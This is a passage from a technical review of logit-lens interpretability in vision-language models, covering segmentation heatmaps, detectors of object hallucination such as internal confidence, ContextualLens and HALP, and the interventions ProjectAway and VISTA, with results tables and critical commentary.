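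The length of h no longer matters. There is also no softmax, so "kitten" and "cat" can both score highly at the same patch. They had written that, under the February loss, raising the probability of "cat" does not suppress "kitten". The October paper instead lists this suppression as a problem with softmax, and the arithmetic supports the later view.

The new score is closer to the logit lens than it seems. With RMSNorm and all its learned multipliers set to 1, a word's score before softmax is

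w · Norm(h) = √D · ‖w‖ · R

where D is the number of coordinates. Within one word's map, √D and ‖w‖ are constants, so the two maps would look identical. If a readout already includes the normalisation, most of the benefit must therefore come from dropping softmax. A comparison with normalised scores before softmax would test this.

To make a mask, they set negative values to zero, smooth the map slightly and set each picture's threshold at one standard deviation above the map's mean, so they don't need one threshold that suits every word. For a phrase, they average the rows of its main words.

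If the image comes before the phrase, the phrase affects the map only through this average. The visual tokens are then the same for "the left car" and "the right car", so the map can separate the cars only if their patches score differently on "left" and "right". In one example, the map's highest values were on the correct car, the grey one on the left.

They also trained models on the angle. The loss for a patch on the object is

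g = (cos m − cos(α + m)) / (1 + cos m)

where α is the angle between h and w, and m is a fixed margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The loss for any other patch is 1 − g. As before, each group has its own average. A perfectly aligned patch has g = 0, and a patch at right angles to the word has g = 0.72.

The margin keeps the training signal from fading too early. With a plain cosine loss, the gradient shrinks to zero as a patch approaches the word's direction, but with the margin, a patch exactly aligned with the word still has about half the gradient of one at right angles to it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4 on RefCOCO with the full loss and 67.9 without the margin.

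This training used exact object masks instead of boxes, which may account for part of its advantage over Logit Lens Loss. The next table compares the two on RefCOCO. SAM and its successor SAM2 are general segmentation models that can outline the object in a given box. Here the box comes from the heatmap, so the heatmap determines which object they outline. The Logit Lens Loss results use SAM and the rest use SAM2.

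| Map | LLaVA-1.5-7B: threshold | LLaVA-1.5-7B: with SAM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: threshold | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, original model | 59.4 | not given | 63.2 | 71.3 |
| Logit lens, Logit Lens Loss | 67.8 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| Angle, original model | 64.6 | 75.1 | 66.2 | 77.4 |
| Angle, angular loss | 69.1 | 78.4 | 73.4 | 82.7 |

Changing the score without any training gained 3 to 5 points, and the angular loss added another 5 to 7. SAM2 then added about 9 more, which suggests many of the remaining errors were in the outline rather than the choice of object.

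The scores in this table are cumulative IoU, which divides the total overlap across all pictures by the total union, so large objects count for more. If one map has an overlap of 90 pixels and a union of 100, and another has an overlap of 1 and a union of 10, the mean IoU is 50%, but the cumulative IoU is 91/110, or 83%. This measure may partly explain why the logit lens reached 63.2 here and only 16.1 in the test by Feucht and colleagues, although the models, pictures and thresholds also differed.

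The same Qwen2.5-VL maps did much worse on ImageNet-S50, a set covering 50 ImageNet classes. The logit lens had an mIoU of 28.8 and the angle 36.9. The angular training on RefCOCO raised the mIoU to 57.4 overall, and from 33.5 to 51.6 on the 24 classes with no counterpart among COCO's categories. The model had therefore learned something that generalized beyond COCO's vocabulary.

These trained maps describe a modified model, so they are of limited use for finding out why the original LLaVA made a mistake, but they may still help explain the modified model's own answers. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the highest-scoring patches with an average patch, Qwen's accuracy at locating the described object fell from 91.8% to 77.4%. Replacing the same number of random patches lowered it to 87.6%. This confirms that the high-scoring patches matter more than random ones, but we would expect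 that of any map that roughly covers the object.

### How the maps compare with segmentation systems

Several systems add parts to a vision-language model and train them to draw masks. LISA, for instance, adds a special output token and a mask decoder, and GLaMM adds a second image encoder and a pixel decoder. The table gives their cumulative IoU next to that of Qwen2.5-VL with the angular loss.

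| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 74.1 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| GLaMM | 79.5 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| PSALM | 83.6 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Angular loss, threshold only | 73.4 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Angular loss with SAM2 | 82.7 | 74.5 | 75.4 |

The thresholded map is about as good as LISA, which is impressive for a grid of coarse squares with no mask decoder. It approaches the best systems only with SAM2, so the high scores in the last row are partly due to SAM2.

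Attention can do much better than the raw baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. A method that selects a few attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, without further training, and passes the result to SAM reached 74.2 on RefCOCO, close to the 75.1 for the angular map with SAM2. Some attention heads therefore contain an object's location, as the visual tokens do, and raw attention may do poorly because it combines these heads with many irrelevant ones.

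Newer segmentation models can segment an object from a written description. One of them, SAM3-I, scored 71.7 on RefCOCO. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also used its masks instead of human annotations for the angular training, and the resulting thresholded maps scored 69.6. Running SAM3-I directly would be simpler and slightly more accurate for someone who only needs an outline.

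## Can the readouts tell real objects from hallucinated ones?

The heatmaps in the previous section show where an object's word scores highly, assuming the object is in the picture. But vision-language models also mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. For example, a model might add a microwave to its description of a kitchen because most kitchens have one. If the logit lens can decode words for real objects from the visual tokens but not for hallucinated ones, it could check a caption without external verification.

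On average, the readouts separate real objects from hallucinated ones. The simplest method searches the whole picture for a word and is only moderately accurate. Checking the patches that the model attends to while writing the word seems to work better. Reported scores are also high for detectors trained on labelled examples, but most of these detectors read the positions where the answer forms instead of the image.

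### How to count hallucinations

CHAIR, a standard measure, compares the objects in a caption with the objects that annotators have marked in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose one caption mentions four objects, one of which is absent from the picture, and another mentions six that are all present. CHAIR_I is then 1/10, or 10%, and CHAIR_S is 1/2, or 50%. When Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 5,000 COCO pictures, CHAIR_I was 14.6% and CHAIR_S was 51.1%, so about half of the captions mentioned at least one absent object.

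CHAIR on COCO covers only the dataset's 80 categories and their synonyms, so it doesn't count an invented chandelier as a hallucination. A model can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether a single object is in the picture. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with objects in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate.

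Both measures require annotations of what is in the picture, so they can evaluate a model on a labeled dataset but can't check a caption of a new photograph. A detector based on the model's internal states could check such a caption without annotations.

### Internal confidence

Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability that the logit lens gives an object's word anywhere in the picture, at any layer:

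c(o) = max over all layers ℓ and visual tokens i of p(o at ℓ, i)

They call c(o) the model's internal confidence that object o is present. For example, suppose a caption of a dog on a lawn mentions a dog and a frisbee, but there is no frisbee. With three patches and three layers, the probabilities might be:

| Layer | "dog", patch 1 | "dog", patch 2 | "dog", patch 3 | "frisbee", patch 1 | "frisbee", patch 2 | "frisbee", patch 3 |
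|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 12% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Late | 48% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The internal confidence is 48% for "dog" and 4% for "frisbee". With a 10% threshold, which Jiang and colleagues later used for LLaVA, the dog counts as real and the frisbee as a hallucination.

In a first test, covering all 80 COCO categories and 5,000 pictures, internal confidence in LLaVA and InstructBLIP tended to be higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. This comparison is fairly easy because most absent objects are ones no model would mention, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, whereas hallucinated objects usually suit the scene.

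The harder test used only objects the models had mentioned when captioning another 5,000 COCO pictures. The baseline was the model's output probability for the object's word. The table gives average precision (mAP) and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one.

| Score | LLaVA: mAP | LLaVA: AUC | InstructBLIP: mAP | InstructBLIP: AUC |
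|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Internal confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Jiang and colleagues report that internal confidence improves mAP by 22.45% in LLaVA (from 0.49 to 0.60) and by 47.17% in InstructBLIP (from 0.53 to 0.78). These percentages are relative gains; the absolute gains are 0.11 and 0.25.

The baseline was also very weak. Its AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance, so the output probability in this test carried almost no information about whether an object was real. Internal confidence clearly carries some, but with LLaVA a hallucinated object still scores higher than a real one about a third of the time.

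AUC is easier to interpret here than mAP. More than three quarters of the objects in LLaVA's captions were real, so if real objects are the positive class, as the paper states, a random ordering should have an mAP above 0.75. The baseline's mAP of 0.49 would make sense if the researchers balanced the two groups or averaged the precision over both.

### What the maximum leaves out

In LLaVA-1.5, internal confidence is the largest of 18,432 readings, so one stray reading is enough to make an absent object look real. In the example above, "frisbee" would have beaten "dog" if it had reached 60% at a single patch in the middle layer. Even if each reading had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident, at least one would do so in 84% of pictures. That calculation treats the readings as independent, and the real figure would be lower because neighbouring patches and layers give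 similar readings.

The errors may also be systematic. Vilas and colleagues found that after they deleted an object, many background patches in an image classifier still decoded to the object's class. If the same happens in LLaVA's encoder, patches of an ordinary kitchen could decode to "microwave" when there is no microwave. If the model also hallucinated a microwave, the readout would wrongly confirm it.

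Object names with several tokens can cause false matches here, as they do in the heatmaps. For example, a real dog in the image could give a hallucinated "hot dog" a high score.

Finally, the score only measures whether any part of the image supports a word. That may be enough for "Is there a dog?", but not for "What colour is the ball?", because a patch of blue sky can support the answer "blue" whatever the colour of the ball.

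### Comparing patches with the answer in context

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, try to fix this with ContextualLens. Their method replaces the word's fixed row in the unembedding matrix with the hidden states of the model's own answer:

1. Average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and every visual token's state at another chosen layer.
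3. Take the highest similarity. A low value suggests a hallucination.

The state for "blue" in an answer about a ball can contain information about the ball, so it should match a blue ball better than a blue sky. Averaging also handles answers with several tokens, such as a street name. In one example, a model asked about someone's hair wrongly answers "green" when only the jacket is green. The answer passes the logit lens check because "green" is detected in the picture, while ContextualLens gives it a low score.

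Phukan and colleagues tested the method on HQH, a set of short questions about pictures, with 250 test questions per category. The table gives the mAP for two models. "Random" is the score of a random ordering, and "output" is the highest probability the model gave to any token of its answer.

| Category | Qwen2-VL: random | Qwen2-VL: logit lens | Qwen2-VL: output | Qwen2-VL: ContextualLens | InternLM: random | InternLM: logit lens | InternLM: output | InternLM: ContextualLens |
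|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Text in the picture | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.772 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.623 |
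| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.898 | 0.946 | 0.885 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.835 | 0.811 |

For attributes, relations and comparisons, the logit lens performs close to chance in both models, as we would expect if it can't connect a colour to its object. ContextualLens does better in 13 of the 14 cases, although some margins are tiny.

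The output probability is a stronger baseline than the logit lens, beating it in 12 of the 14 comparisons, although it failed in the captioning test. It also requires no extra computation. ContextualLens clearly beats the output probability on attributes, actions and comparisons in Qwen2-VL, but it does much worse on text in InternLM and worse on counts in both models. Phukan and colleagues explain that a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two". In one picture of people, the answers "2" and "3" had similarities to the patches of 0.892 and 0.891, and the wrong answer had the slightly higher one.

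The method needs no training, but it needs labelled examples to choose its two layers. Phukan and colleagues used 250 validation questions per category. When they chose InternLM's layers for each category using only the other categories, the scores hardly changed, except for text, where the score fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

### Equal attention, different words

Another approach is to check only the patches the model attends to as it writes the object's word. An earlier detector, introduced in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), uses the amount of attention from the object's word to the image in the middle layers. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) summarises the finding behind it as higher attention weights for real objects than for hallucinated ones.

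*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO pictures and measured each word's attention to the image. For object words, this attention was high in the first two layers, low in layers 3 to 19, highest in layers 20 to 27, and lower again at the end. In layers 20 to 27, it was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with the peak at somewhat different layers.

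The two findings are compatible because the older detector uses layers 5 to 18. Later tests of the same detector show that attention in those layers helps to detect hallucinations. Equal attention in layers 20 to 27 only rules out a general lack of attention to the image there.

Wang and colleagues then decoded the most attended patches. When LLaVA wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", presumably pieces of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that didn't decode to a phone. Their detector turns this difference into a rule:

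1. Keep the nouns in the caption that pay more than 15% of their attention to the image in layers 20 to 27.
2. For each noun, find the three most attended visual tokens.
3. Decode each of these with the logit lens and take the top word.
4. If none of the three words is close enough in meaning to the noun, count the noun as a hallucination.

The next table compares it with three other detectors on captions of 500 COCO pictures, using labels from CHAIR. Precision and recall measure how well each detector finds hallucinated objects, and F1 combines the two.

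| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Amount of attention, layers 5–18 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Words decoded from attended patches | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The new detector clearly outperforms internal confidence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to checking the patches behind the word instead of the whole picture. That is plausible, but their rule also accepts synonyms, so "vehicle" can confirm "car", while internal confidence requires a piece of the exact word. Giving internal confidence the same list of synonyms would show how much of the gap comes from checking only those patches.

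The choice of three patches also matters. According to the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, F1 is 0.70 with one patch, 0.75 with two, 0.76 with four and 0.73 with five. The precision and recall for three patches are identical to those in the main comparison, so the researchers seem to have chosen the number using the test data. F1 with two or four patches is still well above 0.68.

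F1 was lower in the other models, at 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 for Shikra and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the logit lens produced meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, which fits the low readability that Neo and colleagues found in a smaller version. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation caused by sink tokens, which decode to fragments unrelated to the picture. If the three most attended tokens are sinks, the detector will flag a real object as hallucinated.

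### Two kinds of hallucination and their remedies

To find out why the model attends to these patches, Wang and colleagues masked them in the picture and generated the caption again. The results fell into two groups:

- **Visual uncertainty:** the hallucinated object disappears. In one picture, LLaVA had attended to folds in clothing and mentioned a handbag. With the patches masked, the handbag was gone from the caption.
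- **Contextual prior:** the object stays, and attention moves to other patches. A microwave remained in the description of a kitchen even after masking. The attended patches had decoded to "vent", apparently a real object in the picture.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior. This ratio may be too high, because any change to a picture can change the caption enough that it omits an object by chance. Masking random patches would show how often this happens.

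Each group has its own remedy. For visual uncertainty, the new caption of the masked picture is already the correction. For contextual prior, the method changes the scores from which the model picks its next word:

scores = (1 − α) · scores decoded from the most attended patch + α · the model's own scores for the masked picture

The best value of α was 0, which discards the model's own scores at that position and outputs what the patch decodes to. Raising α to 0.3 increased CHAIR_S from 26.8% to 33.1%. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO pictures. PAI is an earlier method that amplifies attention to the image and contrasts the model's outputs with and without it.

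| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Masking for all detected hallucinations | 34.2% | 13.9% |
| Patch scores for all detected hallucinations | 40.8% | 16.4% |
| Each remedy for its own group | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| PAI | 29.8% | 13.2% |

The combination roughly halves the hallucinations and works better than either remedy alone. PAI does almost as well, which is some evidence against the claim that attention isn't the problem. It doesn't refute the claim, because much of PAI's improvement may come from the contrast with the no-image output.

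On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 pictures with detailed annotations, the share of LLaVA's responses with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the share of real objects it mentioned stayed at about 51%, so the gains did not come from shorter lists of objects. The improvement was smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose CHAIR_S on COCO fell from 31.4% to 24.0%, just below PAI's 24.7%.

Replacing a word with a decoded one can introduce other errors. In the corrected kitchen caption, "a microwave" becomes "a ventilation system", which may well be right. Another corrected caption mentions "two Hinweis signs", with a German word for "notice". CHAIR wouldn't count either phrase as an error even if the object were absent, because neither names an object in a COCO category. So some of the improvement on COCO could come from moving errors outside the 80 categories that CHAIR checks.

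### How the answer settles across layers

The logit lens can also decode the position that is about to produce the object's word, which shows how the answer develops. Unlike the visual tokens, this position can include information from the question and the caption so far.

Shoby, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Causes Hallucination*, found that the top word at this position tends to change more often before a hallucination. Before a real "cat", the readings in one example went from "grass" to "cat" and stayed there. Before a hallucinated "dish", they went through "apple", "sink", "lemon" and "soap". The researchers measure this with an Overthinking Score:

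score = (number of different top words / number of layers) × average entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a layer, and it is zero when one word has all the probability. If 8 different words rank first across the layers of a 32-layer model and the average entropy is 2, the score is 8/32 × 2 = 0.5. With 24 different words and an average entropy of 3.6, the score is 2.7. The "cat" and "dish" examples scored 0.388 and 2.701.

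Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) report a similar pattern in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*. In their logit lens readings, truthful words gain probability at earlier layers than hallucinated ones.

Shoby and colleagues go further and argue that the intermediate words cause the error. In their account, "sink" and "soap" push the model towards "dish". They find words closely related to the final one in the intermediate layers for 64% of hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, 83% in Gemma-3 and 85% in Qwen3-VL. But their own figures show that related words also appear before the model names real objects. In LLaVA-1.5, the average similarity between the final word and its closest intermediate word was 40.6% for hallucinated objects and 41.6% for real ones. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, it was only 3 to 6 percentage points higher for hallucinated objects. Related intermediate words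 are therefore normal. When the words keep changing between layers, it may just mean that the image gives the model little evidence. Showing that the intermediate words contribute to hallucinations would require an experiment that removes them.

The score can help detect hallucinations even if it doesn't cause them. Shoby and colleagues combined it with the entropy and attention at each layer and trained small classifiers on these features. They used 4,000 COCO pictures, a tenth of them for testing, with objects labelled by GPT-4o. The table compares the AUC of their gradient-boosting classifier with those of two other trained detectors. MetaToken uses features of the output probabilities and attention, and its figures are for the gradient-boosting version.

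| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemma-3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of attention, layers 5–18 | 0.851 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| MetaToken | 0.890 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| Overthinking Score and other features | 0.897 | 0.856 | 0.867 |

The advantage over MetaToken is large in Gemma-3 and negligible in LLaVA-1.5. However, in another version of the classifier, adding the Overthinking Score to the other features raised LLaVA's AUC from 0.866 to 0.897, so the score provides some information that the other features lack.

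The attention detector does quite well on LLaVA, which is further evidence that the amount of attention is relevant. Its AUC falls to 0.77 when the object's word is closely related to the type of scene, compared with 0.86 for the new detector.

The early layers also contain useful information. The AUC for LLaVA was 0.85 with features from only the first five layers, 0.84 with the last layer alone, and 0.90 with all layers together. These features include attention, so the early result doesn't mean that the decoded words are already meaningful in those layers.

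The gradient-boosting detector, trained on COCO, also worked well on AMBER, with an AUC of 0.86. The logistic-regression version did much worse, with an AUC of 0.71. The gradient-boosting detector's average precision was only 37%, but hallucinated objects seem to be rare in that test. Another trained detector performed at chance there with an average precision of 2.3%, which suggests that about one object in 44 was hallucinated.

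### Predicting an error before the answer begins

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a model produced its first word, whether it would hallucinate. They trained small neural networks as probes on three kinds of internal state: the average output of the image encoder, the last visual token inside the language model, and the last position of the question. The 10,000 questions came from six existing benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER. GPT-4 judged the answers of eight models and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

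The mean AUC across the eight models was 0.69 for the encoder's output, 0.69 for the last visual token and 0.87 for the last position of the question. The last two were measured at the language model's final layer. The AUC at the question position was above 0.89 in seven of the models, but only 0.61 in FastVLM-7B. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.92 in the middle and 0.93 at the end.

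The probe used only the last visual token, so this result doesn't show that visual tokens in general are poor evidence. In a LLaVA-style model, that token corresponds to the bottom-right corner of the picture. Neo and colleagues found no sign that LLaVA's last row of visual tokens contains a summary of the picture, so there is little reason to expect the last token to reveal a hallucination elsewhere.

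The high score for the question position may also have little to do with the picture. The models hallucinated on 47% of the questions about time and video but on 7% of those about attributes, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the type of question. Within individual categories, the average AUC falls to 0.80 for attributes and 0.71 for relationships, although it remains 0.88 for objects. A probe trained on the question without the picture would be a useful control.

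Once trained, a probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to run, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token answer. The model can then decline to answer or pass the question to a stronger model. The Overthinking Score detector raises the average running time from 4.2 to about 5.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues' method needs a second caption whenever it has to classify a hallucination.

| Detector | What it reads | Labelled examples | What it checks | Reported result |
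|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | All visual tokens | To set a threshold | Any object word | AUC 0.68 in LLaVA, 0.83 in InstructBLIP |
| Attended patches | Three visual tokens per word | To choose settings | Each object in a caption | F1 0.79 in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Overthinking Score and other features | The position that produces the word | 3,600 pictures | Each object in a caption | AUC 0.90 in LLaVA-1.5 |
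| HALP | The last position of the question | 8,000 questions | The answer as a whole | Average AUC 0.87 over eight models |

The results in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. HALP mixes many kinds of error and can't identify which word will be wrong, while the other three check individual objects. The 2025 survey had already noted that hallucination detectors for multimodal models lack reliable benchmarks.

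Combining statistics from individual patches with hidden states may work better than using either alone. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses both and reports up to 90% accuracy for single words. Like pixel accuracy, this figure can be misleading, because a detector that never flags anything scores well if most words are correct.

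## Can hallucinations be reduced by acting on the readouts?

After a detector flagged an object, Wang and colleagues changed the caption by masking patches or substituting a decoded word. Three other methods change the model's internal states. ProjectAway subtracts an object's vector from the visual tokens, VISTA strengthens the image's influence during text generation, and EAZY blanks a few visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, these three methods reduce the share of captions with a hallucinated object by about a fifth to nearly two thirds. However, decoded words account for only part of this effect, and some of the reduction may come from less detailed captions.

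### Subtracting a word from the visual tokens

ProjectAway, by Jiang and colleagues, removes a chosen object such as "fork" in four steps:

1. Run the object's name through the language model as text, and take the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer. Call this vector t.
2. At another chosen layer, multiply each visual token's state k by t, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products to get p = k · t.
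3. If p is zero or negative, leave the visual token alone.
4. If p is positive, replace k with k′ = k − α · (p / ‖t‖²) · t, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The expression (p / ‖t‖²) · t is the component of the visual token k along the word's vector t, and the edit subtracts α times this component. The vector t is a hidden state of the word, not its row in the unembedding matrix, so the logit lens helps choose which objects to remove but doesn't supply the direction of the edit.

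Suppose t is (2, 0) and a visual token's state is (3, 4). Then p is 6, ‖t‖² is 4, and the component along t is 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0).

| Weight α | New state | Amount along the word's direction | Length of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | (−1.5, 4) | −1.5 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | (−7.5, 4) | −7.5 | 8.5 |

Only a weight of 1 erases the component, and larger weights reverse it. Jiang and colleagues use 3.5 for LLaVA and 1.5 for InstructBLIP. At 3.5, a visual token that pointed towards "fork" ends up pointing away from it two and a half times as strongly.

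Reversal can also weaken the other information at that patch relative to the whole state. The second coordinate stays at 4, but its share of the vector's length falls from 80% to 47%, and the next layer normalises the state before using it. The effect should be milder in a real model, where the component along one word is usually a small part of a state with thousands of coordinates.

### Hallucinated objects are easier to remove than real ones

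Jiang and colleagues first tested the edit on 5,000 COCO images, using the annotations to tell hallucinated objects from correctly detected ones. The table shows how often an object disappeared from the new caption.

| Objects subtracted | LLaVA: one at a time | LLaVA: all together | InstructBLIP: one at a time | InstructBLIP: all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 86.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% | 74.3% |
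| Correctly detected | 6.9% | 8.3% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

This difference is useful because subtracting a real object by mistake usually does no harm. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they appear more weakly in the visual tokens. The formula doesn't quite support this, because it subtracts in proportion to the component and so reverses a strong component just as completely as a weak one.

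A more likely reason that real objects survive the edit is that the model has other evidence for them. A dog's patches may also hold "fur" and "ear", which the edit leaves largely alone. In LLaVA, the edit is made at layer 19, so the caption's words can still draw on unedited visual tokens in earlier layers. The explanation based on earlier layers can't apply to InstructBLIP, where the edit is made at layer 1.

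The removal rates also overstate the improvement, because the new captions contain new errors. In LLaVA, subtracting all the hallucinated objects together removed 72.8% of them, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell only from 4,372 to 3,348, or 23%. About 1,190 of the original ones must have remained, so roughly 2,160 were new, about two for every three removed. In InstructBLIP, the total fell by 41%. The number of correctly detected objects hardly changed in either model.

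When Jiang and colleagues subtracted the correctly detected objects instead, the number of hallucinated objects rose from 4,372 to 4,583 in LLaVA and from 4,545 to 5,078 in InstructBLIP. Subtracting an arbitrary object's vector therefore doesn't reduce hallucinations. ProjectAway is also unlikely to work mainly by removing a direction that all text vectors share.

### Removing objects without knowing the answer

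New photographs have no annotations, so the full pipeline subtracts the objects whose internal confidence is below 10% for LLaVA or 20% for InstructBLIP. The next table gives the results on 500 other COCO pictures. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. Beam search, which ProjectAway also uses, keeps several candidate captions and chooses among them at the end. OPERA is an earlier method that penalises attention patterns linked to hallucination. The published table swaps the headings of its two CHAIR columns, as a comparison with the paper's other tables shows, so the table here corrects them.

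| Method | LLaVA: hallucinated objects | LLaVA: CHAIR_S | LLaVA: CHAIR_I | InstructBLIP: hallucinated objects | InstructBLIP: CHAIR_S | InstructBLIP: CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 532 | 49.2% | 14.2% | 512 | 57.0% | 23.3% |
| Beam search | 583 | 52.4% | 15.0% | 564 | 53.4% | 14.6% |
| OPERA | 462 | 44.8% | 12.8% | 472 | 45.6% | 13.9% |
| ProjectAway | 444 | 42.0% | 12.2% | 419 | 43.8% | 12.5% |

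Compared with beam search, ProjectAway reduces the number of hallucinated objects by 24% in LLaVA and 26% in InstructBLIP. Its advantage over OPERA is only 4% in LLaVA and 11% in InstructBLIP.

A better detector might not help LLaVA much. Using the annotations, which amount to a perfect detector, reduced hallucinations by 23%, about the same as using internal confidence. In InstructBLIP, using the annotations reduced hallucinations by 41%, so the detector seems to limit the method there.

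Jiang and colleagues also tested two newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1. They report the same recall of real objects before and after the edit, 63.12% in one model and 53.28% in the other. Identical recall in both models would be unlikely if the captions changed, so the recall figures need rechecking.

ProjectAway requires no training, but its settings depend on labelled pictures. For LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the researchers tried every combination of the layer to edit and the layer that supplies the word's vector, with 33 options for each, on 500 COCO pictures. They rejected any that removed real objects from the captions. In LLaVA, the middle layers worked best and many combinations were acceptable. In InstructBLIP, most combinations removed real objects, and the best choice was layers 1 and 2. At high weights, captions became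 nonsensical and eventually mentioned no COCO objects at all, real or hallucinated.

The evidence outside COCO's object categories consists of examples. In one, InstructBLIP's description of a coastline no longer mentioned boats and people after the intervention, but it added "several cars". Other examples show corrected colours and counts. Jiang and colleagues did not test longer statements, such as a description of two objects interacting.

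### How word rankings change during a caption

VISTA starts from readings at a different place. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, applied the logit lens to the positions where the model writes its caption instead of the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 described 500 COCO pictures, and GPT-4o listed three kinds of word for each: correct words in the caption, hallucinated words in the caption, and words for visible things that the caption left out. The researchers then tracked the rank of each word at every layer and every step of the caption. They report three patterns:

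- As the caption gets longer, words for things in the picture fall in the ranking and hallucinated words rise.
- Words with visual content, including hallucinated ones, rank highest shortly before the last layer. The last layer favours words such as "a" and "this".
- Words for visible things that the caption leaves out still have an average rank of about 5,000 out of 32,000.

Li and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a gradual loss of visual information, but part of it could have a simpler cause. Once a caption has mentioned a dog, it is less likely to mention it again, so "dog" should fall in the ranking. If hallucinations tend to occur late in captions, the hallucinated words should also rise late, when the model is about to write them.

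The third pattern also needs a comparison. A random vocabulary entry would have an average rank of about 16,000, but a common English noun probably outranks most code fragments and foreign words regardless of the image. The ranks of common nouns for objects that are neither shown in the image nor mentioned in the caption would show how much of the difference comes from the image.

### VISTA's two interventions

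The first intervention strengthens the image's influence. For each picture, VISTA runs the prompt once with the image and once without it, and subtracts the second hidden state at the last position from the first. This gives a steering vector v for each layer. At every step of the caption, it changes the state h at each layer:

h′ = (h + λv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

The fraction restores the state's original length. The strength λ is 0.17 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, 0.12 for Shikra and 0.10 for MiniGPT-4.

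The second intervention uses the logit lens directly. It averages the lens scores from the five layers before the last and mixes them into the model's final scores:

scores = 0.7 · final scores + 0.3 · average lens scores

This should favour words that rank highly before the last layer, where predictions shift towards grammar. The table shows CHAIR_S on 500 COCO pictures with greedy decoding. PAI is the attention-amplifying method from the previous section.

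| Model | No intervention | PAI | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4% | 22.8% | 20.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2% | 29.2% | 19.8% |
| Shikra | 56.8% | 40.8% | 31.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0% | not given | 27.4% |

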